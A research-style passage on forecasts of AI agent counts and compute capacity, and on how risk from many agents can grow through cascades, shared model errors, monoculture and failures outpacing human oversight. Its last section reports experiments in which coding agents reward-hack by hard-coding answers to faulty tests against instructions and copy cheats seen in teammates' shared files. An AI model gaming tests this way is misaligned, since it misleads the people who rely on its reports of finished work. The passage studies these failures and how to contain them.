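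Forecasts of the number of agents are more dramatic. Gartner (2026) expects the average company in the Global Fortune 500, a list of the world's largest firms by revenue, to have more than 150,000 agents in use by 2028, up from fewer than 15 in 2025. That would mean more than 75 million agents across the 500 companies, and growth of about 22-fold a year for three years. For a rough comparison, Exame reports Microsoft data showing that the number of agents active in its Microsoft 365 office software grew 15-fold in a year. At that rate, 15 agents would become about 50,000 in three years, a third of what Gartner expects, and growth rates usually fall as the base gets larger.

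IDC, a market research company, forecast in 2025 that the world would have 1.3 billion agents by 2028. Microsoft, which sells tools for building agents, sponsored that forecast.

In a survey by the consultancy Deloitte, about 23% of companies were using agents to at least a moderate extent, and 74% expected to be doing so within two years. Reaching 74% would require much faster growth than McKinsey measured among large organisations between 2025 and 2026. At the rate McKinsey measured, 23% would grow to about 49% in two years, assuming adoption could eventually reach 100%.

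The *AI 2027* scenario, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, mainly forecasts what AI will be able to do. *Compute Forecast*, one of its supporting papers, projects that by the end of 2027 a leading AI company will be able to use 6% of its computing power to run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person. In December 2025 the group released a new model that predicted the full automation of coding about three years later than its previous model had.

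The hardware part of the forecast has held up better. In the paper's forecast, the world's AI computing power grows from the equivalent of 10 million Nvidia H100 chips to 100 million by the end of 2027, or about 2.3-fold a year. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that peak computing power grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. Computing power has therefore kept pace with the scenario so far, but that is not evidence that superintelligence will arrive on the scenario's schedule.

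### Expectations that have come due

Few forecasts about agents have reached their deadline, but some related ones have. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their organisation's workforce within a year. In the 2026 survey, 14% reported that it had.

American firms made more accurate forecasts when the Census Bureau asked whether they expected to use AI in the next six months. In February 2024, 5.4% of firms used it, and firms' answers implied that about 6.6% would by early autumn. The actual figure that September was about 6%, so AI use grew about half as much as firms had expected.

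In both cases, the actual result was roughly half of what people inside companies had predicted. Applying the same discount to Deloitte's figures would cut the expected rise from 51 percentage points to about 25, so about 48% of companies would be using agents at the end of the two years, very close to the 49% that McKinsey's growth rate implies. The agreement is partly luck, since one of the two cases concerns jobs and the other a time when agents barely existed, but 48% is still more believable than Deloitte's 74%.

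Epoch AI made the most accurate forecast so far by extending a curve through Ramp's payment data, without relying on opinions. It was about right for September 2026. Extrapolating a measured trend for about a year seems to work reasonably well. But there is no comparable data series for the number of agents, and the forecasts for 2028 have hardly any past data to extrapolate from.

### From chips to simultaneous agents

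Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how many tokens 3.4 million of Nvidia's Blackwell chips could produce if they all ran Kimi K2.6, a model with downloadable weights from the Chinese company Moonshot. Those chips made up roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

A language model handles a request in two stages. It first reads the whole input at once, which takes so much calculation that the chips' calculating speed limits this stage. It then writes its answer one token at a time. Memory speed limits this stage, because for each new token the chips must fetch the model's parameters and a stored record of the text so far from memory.

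Suppose a rack of 72 chips handles *B* requests together, each with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. In Epoch's idealised version, the two kinds of work take this long in milliseconds:

calculation ≈ 1.5*B*

memory ≈ 869 + 0.5*B*

The 869 milliseconds is the time needed to fetch the parameters a thousand times, once for each output token. All the requests in a batch share these fetches. The chips can calculate and fetch at the same time, so the batch takes as long as the slower of the two. A batch of 100 requests takes 919 milliseconds, or about 9 per request. With 869 requests, calculating and fetching each take about 1,300 milliseconds, or 1.5 per request. In larger batches, calculating takes longer than fetching, so the time per request stops falling.

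Epoch compared its formulas with 111 test runs and found that chips achieved about 65% of their rated calculation speed and 30% of their rated memory speed. Correcting for this cut the estimate for one rack by more than a third, to about 400,000 tokens a second.

The table gives the totals for inputs of three lengths. A stream is one session in which a model produces output without pause. The number of simultaneous streams is the token total divided by 35 tokens a second, the slowest speed Epoch thinks users will accept. The last column assumes that capacity grew 3.4-fold in 2026, the annual rate Epoch projected.

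| Input per request | Output tokens per second, end of 2025 | Streams, end of 2025 | Streams, end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | 570 million | 1.9 billion |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | 170 million | 580 million |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | 14 million | 49 million |

Making the input 16 times longer cuts output by a factor of 40. A model processes text by comparing each token with those before it, so the work grows faster than the length of the text. Agents often have long inputs because they include a record of what the agent has already done. Epoch treats 25,000 tokens as typical for a coding agent's request, and a long session can reach several hundred thousand.

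Some of the assumptions make the totals too high. Companies also use these chips to train models, no data centre is busy all the time, and Kimi K2.6 is probably much smaller than the best closed models. Its price per output token was less than a seventh of GPT-5.5's.

Other assumptions make them too low. The estimate leaves out the 60% of computing power that was not in Blackwell chips, and it assumes the model has to read all the text in each request from the beginning. Agents mostly reuse text they have already processed, which providers store in a cache. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, more than 85% of agents' tokens come from cached text, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*. Caching saves most of the calculation of reading, though the stored text still takes up memory. The figure of 14 million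 is therefore probably too low even for agents with long records.

### Why other counts differ so much

In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) started from a different bottleneck, the supply of high-bandwidth memory, a scarce component that advanced AI chips need. They used projected memory shipments for 2025 to 2027 to estimate how many chips manufacturers could make, then multiplied that by the number of agents each chip could run at once. They defined an agent as one continuously running session of a model like those behind Claude Code or Codex.

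The result is 33 million to 171 million agents running at once on the most capable models, according to the summary in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. A full-time employee works about 40 of the 168 hours in a week, so agents that never stopped would work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million employees. With a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents. The comparison with employees covers only hours, and an agent may do more in an hour than a person would, or produce something nobody can use.

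Earlier estimates were far lower. In October 2025, Epoch AI calculated that OpenAI alone could run the equivalent of about 7 million digital workers, counting only the tasks that AI could already do. Five months later, 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), a post on a personal blog, estimated 6.8 million for the whole world. It counts only agents that work a 40-hour week on their own and don't spend most of their time waiting for the next instruction. The two figures are similar even though one covers a single company and the other the whole world, so these estimates shouldn't be quoted without their assumptions.

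Speed also matters, because a million copies running at 50 times human speed, as in *AI 2027*, would do as much thinking as 50 million at human speed. A count of agents means little unless you also know the model's size, the length of its input and how fast it runs.

### Registered agents and running agents

The forecasts by Gartner and IDC instead count the agents that companies have set up. An agent that matches invoices with orders counts as one, even if it works for ten minutes a day and uses no computing power the rest of the time. One stream could serve 144 such agents in turn.

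If all of IDC's 1.3 billion agents worked ten minutes a day, spread evenly through the day, they would need about 9 million streams. If they all worked within the same eight hours, they would need 27 million. Both numbers are below the 49 million streams that the Blackwell chips could support at the end of 2026, even with the longest inputs. On the evenly spread schedule, Gartner's 75 million agents would need about half a million. The hardware therefore doesn't rule out either forecast or make it more likely, because a registered agent uses almost no computing power until someone gives it work.

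Other agents use many streams at once. A coding agent may divide a job among dozens of helpers, each with its own session, while the company's register lists a single agent. People judging risk can use the register to check who has permission to do what, but the number of running streams is a better guide to how much agents could do in the next hour.

### Supply and demand

In May 2026, Epoch expected capacity to grow 3.4-fold a year for a fixed model and input length, while demand seemed to be growing about tenfold. The demand estimate was based on proxies. The number of tokens Google processes had grown about tenfold in a year, as had an outside estimate of the total for all providers, which stood at around 5 billion tokens a second. Both figures probably include input as well as output.

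Epoch also estimated how many tokens the world's programmers would need if they used AI as heavily as staff at two large companies. About 30 million people write software, and 47% of developers in a 2025 survey used AI every day. Meta's employees each used about 1 million output tokens a day. Some Apple engineers could spend up to $300 a day, enough for about 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6. If all daily users matched these levels, programmers alone would need 200 million to 4 billion tokens a second. The upper figure is eight times what the Blackwell chips could supply with the longest inputs.

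A newer Epoch estimate by Li shows supply growing faster, with capacity for running agents rising 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. The Russian technology site iXBT's *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) gives the method and a 90% range of 4.2 to 5.1. Li counts all AI chips sold to date and estimates how many requests they could serve at once if each involved 262,000 cached tokens and about 1,000 new ones. This method favors chips with fast, plentiful memory. By this measure, Nvidia's GB300 has eight times the capacity of its older H200, and Blackwell chips account for 73% of capacity but only half of peak computing power. In a check on a real model, Kimi K3, the GB300 reached about half the predicted output.

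The move from 3.4 to 4.6 does not show that supply has accelerated, because the two studies measure different workloads. Li expects a slowdown. The chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much capacity for agents as those sold a year earlier. Total capacity is growing faster, 4.6-fold, because it is still catching up with a recent surge in sales, and its growth will fall towards that of sales. The next generation of chips also brings a smaller improvement, of about 2.2 times per chip. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argues that exponential growth in computing power can probably continue to the end of the decade, unless investors lose confidence, regulation tightens or supplies of chips and energy run short.

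The tenfold growth in demand is more doubtful than either supply figure. Agents on OpenRouter overtook human users in token use in February 2026, and by August they were using 7.3 trillion tokens to the humans' 1.4 trillion. Over those six months, agents' use grew 14-fold and human use 2.8-fold. But cached text accounts for nearly all of agents' growth relative to humans, according to the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which owns part of OpenRouter. Rereading cached text takes much less computing power than processing new text, so demand for computing power has grown more slowly than the token count. OpenRouter also has to guess which customers are agents from signs such as how often they call tools, and it puts some customers in a mixed category.

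Sources agree more about the direction. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026), writing for the chip research company SemiAnalysis, report that long agent sessions now dominate AI providers' traffic. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at public prices, has recently been doubling about every month. A year at that pace would multiply usage by 4,096, so the pace can't last long, but it illustrates how much existing users can increase their demand when they don't pay for it themselves.

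When demand grows faster than supply, the time until a shortage depends on spare capacity. If demand started at a tenth of capacity and grew tenfold a year while supply grew 3.4-fold, demand would reach capacity in just over two years. With supply growing 4.6-fold, it would take three years. If demand started at half of capacity, a shortage would arrive within a year in either case.

Use can never exceed what the chips produce. If it continues to grow tenfold a year, providers must be using up spare capacity, moving customers to smaller models or getting more from each chip through better software. All three are possible for a while, but there are already some signs of strain. By May 2026 Anthropic had reduced usage limits at busy times and was encouraging customers to work at quieter ones. In November, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* still described demand for AI chips as exceeding supply,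 and the memory manufacturer Micron expects shortages of memory and storage to get worse in 2027 and 2028.

### What a shortage would do to prices

A shortage should raise the price of tokens from the largest models, but falling prices for other models could hide it. According to Epoch, the cost of reaching a given level of performance on five tests of mathematics, science and games has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. A company content with last year's quality can therefore pay far less for it than a year ago, even while the newest models stay expensive.

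Other ways of measuring prices give very different answers. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) compiled more than 21,000 posted prices from 86 providers. The price of the same model fell by only about 10% a year, while prices adjusted for the quality of the models on sale fell by about 52% a year. But the price of a completed task stopped falling, because models that reason at length use more tokens, which offsets the lower price per token.

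Zhu's quality-adjusted estimate changes considerably without the tests whose answers may have leaked into the models' training data. The figure per task is more relevant to agents, and it suggests cheaper tokens alone won't make them much cheaper to run.

Epoch expects a shortage to push ordinary users towards smaller models, while the largest are used for work that justifies a high price, such as programming. Providers can also ration without raising prices, by limiting usage or slowing service at busy times, and customers with cheap subscriptions would probably notice first. A shortage of memory would affect agents with long records most. Firms that switched these agents to smaller models might save money but see more mistakes.

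The shortage could also turn into a surplus. Li and Bye note that if the leading AI developers' revenues keep growing fivefold a year, they will reach an annual rate of roughly $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Serving paying customers at current prices with only 20% of the computing power in their estimate would bring in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year. Unless demand grows even faster, prices will fall or some of the chips will stand idle. Cheap surplus capacity would make it worthwhile to run agents on jobs that are hardly worth doing today.

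High prices would be a poor safety measure because they would discourage the least valuable uses of agents, not necessarily the most harmful ones. If the price of running an agent rose from $1 to $10 per job, a shop would stop using one to write product descriptions worth $3 each. But a company whose agent checks and sends payments of $50,000 would hardly notice the extra $9.

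## Why might risk rise faster than the number of agents?

Risk can rise faster than the number of agents when one failure can cause others, when many agents share a weakness, or when failures spread faster than people can stop them. If agents are isolated and fail for unrelated reasons, twice as many agents means roughly twice as many failures, so a forecast of the number of agents also serves as a forecast of the risk.

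### Cascades

Suppose each failure causes *R* further failures on average. Those cause *R*² more, then *R*³, and so on. As long as *R* is below 1, a single initial failure leads to this many failures in total, counting itself:

1 + *R* + *R*² + *R*³ + … = 1 / (1 − *R*)

The total is 2 failures when *R* is 0.5 and 10 when *R* is 0.9. The same small increase in *R* adds far more failures when *R* is close to 1. Raising *R* from 0.50 to 0.55 adds about 0.2 failures, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.95 adds 10.

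If each failure causes more than one further failure on average, the sum has no limit, because each round of failures is larger on average than the one before. A cascade can then grow until it runs out of agents or someone stops it. It may also die out early if the first few failures cause no others. If the number of further failures follows a Poisson distribution (the usual assumption for random counts) with an average of 1.5, a single failure has about a 58% chance of starting a cascade that keeps growing. A system can therefore be past the threshold for a while without a large cascade.

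*R* depends on how many contacts each agent has and how likely each contact is to pass on a failure, so adding contacts alone can push *R* past the threshold. In a hypothetical example, each agent exchanges messages with one in a hundred of the others, each contact has a 1% chance of passing on a failure, and one agent in a thousand fails by itself each day.

| Agents | Contacts per agent | *R* | Initial failures per day | Total failures per day |
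|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 50 | 0.50 | 5 | 10 |
| 8,000 | 80 | 0.80 | 8 | 40 |
| 9,000 | 90 | 0.90 | 9 | 90 |
| 9,500 | 95 | 0.95 | 9.5 | 190 |

Failures rise nineteenfold while the number of agents less than doubles, even though no agent has become less reliable. At 10,000 agents, *R* reaches 1. If each agent kept 50 contacts no matter how many agents there were, *R* would stay at 0.5 and failures would grow only in proportion to the number of agents. An agent that trades in an open market probably gains contacts when strangers set up other agents, but one that works inside a single company's accounting program does not.

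Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, tested how the number of contacts affects the spread of a false claim among six copies of the language model grok-4.3. They planted the claim in one copy and counted how many of its direct contacts accepted it. The average rose from 0.67 with two contacts to 1.33 with four and 1.67 with five. On average, a third of the contacts accepted the claim regardless of how many there were, so the whole increase came from having more contacts.

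The experiment confirms the arithmetic but doesn't measure how easily agents mislead one another in practice. The researchers gave every source a reliability score, and the model always followed the more reliable source, so the scores they chose determined how many contacts accepted the claim. Even with five contacts, the claim reached only a third of the other copies on average, because the rest had more reliable sources.

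Removing contacts also makes agents less accurate, because they have fewer independent opinions to compare. In an example from Niu and colleagues, each of 32 agents has a 65% chance of being right alone and needs at least 16 contacts for a majority vote to be right 90% of the time. Each link passes on a false claim 0.12 times on average before someone corrects the sender. If agents accept a third of the false claims they receive, *R* stays below 1 with up to 24 contacts, so 16 to 24 contacts keep the group both accurate and safe from cascades. If they accept two-thirds, *R* exceeds 1 with 13 or more contacts, so no number of contacts achieves both.

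### When more contacts protect

An agent may also wait until several others have acted before following them. *A simple model of global cascades on random networks* (Watts, 2002) studies such decisions in a random network, where each member switches from one state to another once a certain fraction of its contacts have switched. If the fraction is 18%, a member with five contacts switches as soon as one of them does, since one is 20% of five. A member with six contacts needs two of them to switch first, since one is only 17%.

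Watts calls members that would follow a single contact vulnerable. A small shock can spread across the network only if enough vulnerable members are in contact with each other, which requires

Σ *k*(*k* − 1) *ρₖ* *pₖ* > *z*

Here *pₖ* is the share of members with *k* contacts, *ρₖ* is the probability that such a member is vulnerable, and *z* is the average number of contacts. Extra contacts increase *k*(*k* − 1), because each member can influence more others, but they reduce *ρₖ*, because each contact has less influence on the member. Large cascades are therefore possible only when *z* is within a certain range. With a fraction of 18%, that range is from about one to about six.

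Cascades of all sizes occur near the lower end of the window. Near the upper end, almost every shock dies out immediately, but a rare one spreads to almost the whole network. Watts simulated 1,000 shocks near the upper end and saw only one large cascade, and nothing about the shock that started it had set it apart from the others. A long record of small, contained failures is therefore weak evidence that a network is safe.

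The review *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014) compares this model with ordinary contagion. A contagion can spread widely when its transmission rate is above 1/*z*, whereas Watts's cascades need a switching fraction below 1/*z*. Adding contacts lowers 1/*z*, which makes contagion easier and Watts's cascades harder. Whether extra links endanger a group of agents depends on whether the agents act on one message or wait for several to agree. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) offers some evidence that current agents are closer to the contagion model. It fitted a contagion model to errors spreading among language-model agents, and the errors took over fastest where agents had many connections or communicated through a hub.

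### Shared weaknesses

Agents can also fail together without any contact. Suppose each of *n* agents fails with probability *p* on a given day, and the failures of any two agents have correlation *r*, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if the two always fail together. The variance of the share that fails is

*p*(1 − *p*)(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*)

Correlation makes failures bunch together without changing their average number. If *p* is 1% and there are 10,000 agents, an average of 100 fail each day. The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, measures the typical distance from that average. It is 0.1 percentage points, or 10 agents, when *r* is 0, and 3.1 points, or about 310 agents, when *r* is 0.1.

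Adding agents averages out unrelated failures but not shared ones, because (1 − *r*)/*n* shrinks as *n* grows while *r* stays the same. With a million agents, the standard deviation is 0.01 points if *r* is 0 and 3.1 points if *r* is 0.1.

Even a correlation as low as 0.1 can allow for days when every agent fails at once. Suppose that on 999 days out of 1,000, about 90 of the 10,000 agents fail for unrelated reasons, and on the remaining day a faulty model update makes all of them fail. The average failure rate is still 1%, and *r* is about 0.1. A regulator who watched these agents for a year would have a 69% chance of never seeing the mass failure.

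Risk might rise faster than the number of agents because other people and systems can absorb only so many failures at once. If staff can take over the work of 5,000 agents at short notice, they can cope when 4,000 agents fail together. If 8,000 fail, the work of 3,000 agents goes undone. If 16,000 fail, the work of 11,000 goes undone, so doubling the number of failed agents nearly quadruples the undone work.

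Nobody knows *r* for agents in real use, but language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if each had picked a wrong answer at random. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. These percentages are not values of *r*, because they cover only the cases where both models are wrong and don't measure how often that happens.

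Buying AI models from different companies may reduce shared failures less than one would expect. After allowing for other model characteristics, Kim and colleagues found that two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers only 2 to 7 percentage points more often than models from different companies. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. If that pattern continues, better models will fail less often, but a larger proportion of their failures will be common to several models.

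Shared weaknesses can also make cascades worse. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a model adopts another system's wrong answer more readily when that answer resembles a mistake the model was already likely to make. Similar agents may therefore pass errors to each other more easily, which would raise *R* as well as *r*.

### Monoculture without an accident

Algorithmic monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The term comes from the farming practice that exposes a whole crop to one disease. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that it can do harm even if nothing goes wrong. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own recruiter or a more accurate algorithm that is available to both. The firms then choose in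 random order, and each hires the highest candidate on its list who is still available.

Suppose two firms hire in turn from the same three candidates, only one of whom is good. A recruiter ranks her first 60% of the time, and an algorithm does so 70% of the time. When either gets it wrong, the order is random, so she is equally likely to be second or third. If both firms use the algorithm, the first hires her 70% of the time, and she is next on the shared list in half of the remaining cases, so one of the firms gets her 85% of the time. If each firm uses its own recruiter, the first hires her 60% of the time. In the remaining cases, the second firm's recruiter, who ranks the candidates independently, picks her from the two left 70% of the time, so one of the firms gets her 88% of the time.

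Each of the two firms has a better chance of hiring the good candidate if it uses the algorithm, whatever the other does. Both therefore adopt it, and together they do worse than if neither had, because a second independent opinion can be worth more than a small gain in accuracy. The theorem guarantees this outcome only for some levels of accuracy. If the algorithm ranked the good candidate first 90% of the time, the firms would do better by sharing it.

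Later work suggests the loss is often limited. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) found that results improve greatly if firms consider their rivals' likely choices when deciding whom to interview. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculated the largest possible loss in a similar hiring market and concluded that monoculture does not seem to threaten overall welfare there.

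Individuals can still lose a lot. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen language model to pick the top quarter of applicants for interview. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the firms had picked applicants at random, though part of the difference must come from applicants who really were unsuitable. The market keeps working, so none of this amounts to systemic risk, but it does explain why companies may converge on the same model even when everyone would be better off with some variety.

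### Speed

How far a failure spreads also depends on how long it lasts. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, adapt a formula from the study of epidemics:

*R* = (*λ* / *γ*) × *q*

Here *λ* is how many other agents a failing agent reaches per minute, *q* is the chance that each of them adopts the failure, and *γ* is the rate per minute at which failing agents recover or someone stops them. The average failure therefore lasts 1/*γ* minutes.

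Suppose a failing agent reaches two others a minute and each has a 5% chance of adopting the failure, so it causes an average of one new failure every ten minutes. If people take five minutes on average to stop a failing agent, *R* is 0.5, and if they take 20 minutes, *R* is 2. If the agents become ten times faster while people still take five minutes, *R* rises from 0.5 to 5. To keep *R* below 1, people would have to stop a failing agent in less than a minute on average.

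Once a cascade is growing, every delay in stopping it adds to the damage. If the number of failing agents doubles each minute, one failure becomes about 1,000 in ten minutes and 33,000 in fifteen.

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) expect agents to trade with one another too quickly for people to supervise in real time. They also suggest that the pace might keep rising, because if faster assistants negotiate better deals, every owner has a reason to want a faster one. Each faster assistant would benefit its owner but leave everyone in the market less time to react to a failure.

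The damage then depends on permeability, Tomašev and colleagues' term for how easily events in the agents' markets affect the rest of the economy and vice versa. No single company controls it, because it results from everyone's choices about what to connect. The researchers argue mainly by comparison with high-speed share trading, so they give a reason to expect trouble but don't estimate how likely it is.

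Slow failures can also spread widely if nobody notices them. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) describes a future welfare system in which one agency's agent wrongly marks an applicant as high-risk and other agencies' agents treat the label as fact. Each step could take days, but the label might last for years, so *λ* and *γ* are both low and *R* may still be high.

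That study lists 17 risks in seven categories. One is strong coupling, in which agents amplify errors because they rely on each other. Another is herding, in which different agents settle into the same harmful behaviour. The list comes from earlier research and two imagined scenarios, so it shows what could happen but not how often.

Darius and colleagues also warn that individually safe agents can form an unsafe system. The formulas help explain why. A company can estimate *p* by testing its agent alone, but *R* and *r* also depend on the other agents. An agent could pass every test its owner runs and still belong to a group above the threshold.

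### What keeps failures contained

Limits on permissions can block some of the routes that failures take. Blocking a share *f* of contacts reduces *R* to (1 − *f*)*R*, so it brings a cascade under control if *f* is greater than 1 − 1/*R*. That means blocking just over a third of contacts if *R* is 1.5, and more than four-fifths if *R* is 5. The limits have to cover the routes that failures use, since an agent that can't make payments may still send a false report to one that can. Wu and colleagues found that some supposedly separate test runs could reach each other through a shared network, and that switching off the receiver's network access closed the route.

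Niu and colleagues showed that if each agent has a fixed message allowance to divide among its contacts, adding contacts no longer changes *R*, though *R* can still exceed 1 if the allowance is large enough. Spending limits cap losses even when all agents fail together. If 10,000 agents can each spend $100 a day, they can lose at most $1 million a day in total.

Varied set-ups reduce correlated failure. Suppose 10,000 agents whose failures have a correlation of 0.1 are split equally among ten models that fail independently. The average correlation between two agents falls to about 0.01, and the standard deviation falls from 3.1 percentage points to 1.0. The benefit is smaller if the models share flaws, as Kim and colleagues' results suggest they do. Giving the same model different instructions and data in each company may also help, but the model's own flaws remain.

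Variety can even make cascades easier. In Watts's model, large cascades were possible under a wider range of conditions when members differed in how many contacts it took to sway them, because some well-connected members would then follow a single contact. Differences in how many contacts members had narrowed that range and made random shocks less dangerous, but made shocks to the best-connected members more dangerous. A company that wants protection from both shared flaws and cascades therefore needs different models, none of which acts on a single unconfirmed message.

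Circuit breakers raise *γ* by stopping failing agents sooner. Tomašev and colleagues propose a system in which automated monitors look for suspicious activity, other automated systems freeze accounts or transactions, and people decide the hardest cases. Such a system keeps *R* below 1 if it stops failing agents before they cause, on average, one more failure each. In the speed example, it must stop them within ten minutes on average, or within one minute once they are ten times faster.

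A circuit breaker does little to limit damage that thousands of agents do in the same second, and a monitor that runs on the same model as the agents may miss the same faults that they do. The proposal is still theoretical, and Tomašev and colleagues recommend trying it first in small, supervised markets.

Agents can also catch each other's errors. If an agent has five contacts and each has a one-in-three chance of accepting a false claim from it, *R* is 1.67. A check that caught just over 40% of the false claims would bring *R* below 1, which seems achievable. But more checkers help only if they make different mistakes. If two checkers each miss 10% of errors, together they miss 1% when their mistakes are independent, but still 10% when they miss the same errors.

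Test results on Colombian law suggest that mistakes shared by AI models can be a serious problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but a majority vote of all 15 was right only 84.3% of the time, less often than the best single model (90.5%). Checks against outside evidence, such as a bank balance or a software test, should work better than a vote because they don't depend on the models' shared beliefs.

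### Why a head count gives no date

Among a million agents with an *R* of 0.1, each initial failure leads to about 1.1 failures in total, counting the first. Among ten thousand agents with an *R* of 1.2, one failure could set off a cascade that reaches thousands of them. The smaller group is more dangerous if its agents do important work, so the number of agents is not enough to judge the risk.

*R* and *r* can also change while the number of agents stays the same. If a software supplier lets its customers' agents message each other, *R* may rise overnight. If companies replace several older models with one better model, *r* may rise even as each agent becomes more reliable. Tighter permissions would lower *R* just as suddenly, so the number of agents could grow for years while the risk of a cascade fell.

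*R* also has no single value for the whole economy. A false rumour may spread easily among trading agents and not at all among coding agents, while a faulty software package may do the reverse. Wu and colleagues note that estimating *R* for a real system would require experiments that record how often agents contact each other and how quickly they recover. They have not run such experiments, and their tests measured only separate parts of the process.

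*From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) measured how individual agents respond to errors in the laboratory and used the results to predict which multi-agent systems would spread errors more strongly. Such predictions could help a company choose a safer design, but they only cover systems whose connections the designers know. IDC forecasts 1.3 billion agents by 2028 but doesn't estimate how many will share a model or act on each other's messages, so its forecast isn't enough to predict when systemic risks will become practical.

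## What happens when many agents interact?

In laboratory tests, agents pick up bad behaviour from one another, sometimes very easily. The best evidence concerns reward hacking, which means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong. Suppose a program should add two numbers, but the test expects 2 + 2 to equal 5. A correct program would fail, but an agent could cheat by adding a special rule that returns 5 for those inputs. Vaid told the agents not to do this and to report any task they couldn't complete.

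Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents from six commercial models, fixing the design and analysis of each experiment in advance. An agent here is one session of a model, counted once for each round it worked. At least four-fifths of the sessions used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 with a shared file that listed each teammate's code from the previous round and marked it as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the file, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

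A third of the team agents (133 of 408) cheated in the first round, when the file was still empty, so they can't have copied anyone. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team instructions, which told agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of the agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated when their instructions included that sentence, while only 4 of 68 team agents with an empty file cheated when theirs left it out.

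### Contagion or a shared tendency?

The gap between 94% and 4% doesn't prove that cheating is contagious, meaning that seeing a cheat changes what an agent does. It could instead reflect correlated failure, because agents may be more likely to cheat on some problems than on others. On those problems, one agent might cheat in the first round, and its teammates, which run on the same model, might have cheated in the second round anyway.

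To separate the two, Vaid wrote the file's contents in advance and varied them while keeping the model, problems and rule the same. With gpt-5.6-luna, 44% of agents cheated when the file held no cheat and 96% when it held one accepted cheat. The same change raised the share from 9% to 86% with gpt-4.1, while gpt-5.6-terra went from 17% to 58%. A shared tendency can't explain these increases, because it would be equally strong whether or not the agents could see a cheat.

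When agents see a teammate cheat, they seem to learn both that cheating is allowed and how to do it. When the file included a note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats but left them visible, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw them (34%) still cheated. If a company catches a violation but leaves it in a shared log, other agents may still copy it.

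Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw six neighbours' latest code, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. When the planted honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

Agents didn't choose their neighbours, so those inclined to cheat couldn't have sought each other out, as people might. But Vaid controlled only the first cheater, not who had a cheating neighbour later, so this evidence is weaker than that from the prepared files. The planted agent also can't have started all the cheating, because it had six neighbours and about 21 (11%) of the 191 other agents cheated. Some of the other cheaters may have reacted to failure. In a separate test, 14% of agents cheated after seeing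 six honest teammates fail, while none did after seeing an empty file.

All of this spread happened on one programming problem. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents in the networks cheated, so whether a failure spreads can depend on the task even when the network design is the same.

Contagion is harder to establish in real incidents, where nobody controls which agents see what. After OpenAI agents shared exploits on a message board, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* pointed out that the agents would probably not have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat.

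### Why the model and the task matter

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's tests. In all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test. Other experiments rank models differently. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, trained small models until they learned to trick the grading program, then showed the small models' code to 14 other models. With ten examples in view, Claude Opus 4.7 copied one of the tricks in 85% of its submissions and GPT-5.5 in 0.4%. But when GPT-5.5 failed and could try again, it cheated in about 25% of cases. A model that avoids one kind of cheat on its first attempt may still use another kind, or may cheat on a later attempt.

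Hu and colleagues also worked out when cheats multiply along a chain of agents. Each agent sees *k* passing programs from the agent before it. Let *θ* be the chance that it cheats after seeing one cheat among them, and *u* the chance that it passes when it sees none. A rare cheat becomes more common if

*kθ* / *u* > 1

Suppose agents see five programs and *θ* is 10%. On easy tasks, where *u* is 80%, the ratio is about 0.6 and the cheat dies out, because honest solutions replace it among the examples that later agents see. On hard tasks, where *u* is 30%, the ratio is about 1.7 and the cheat spreads.

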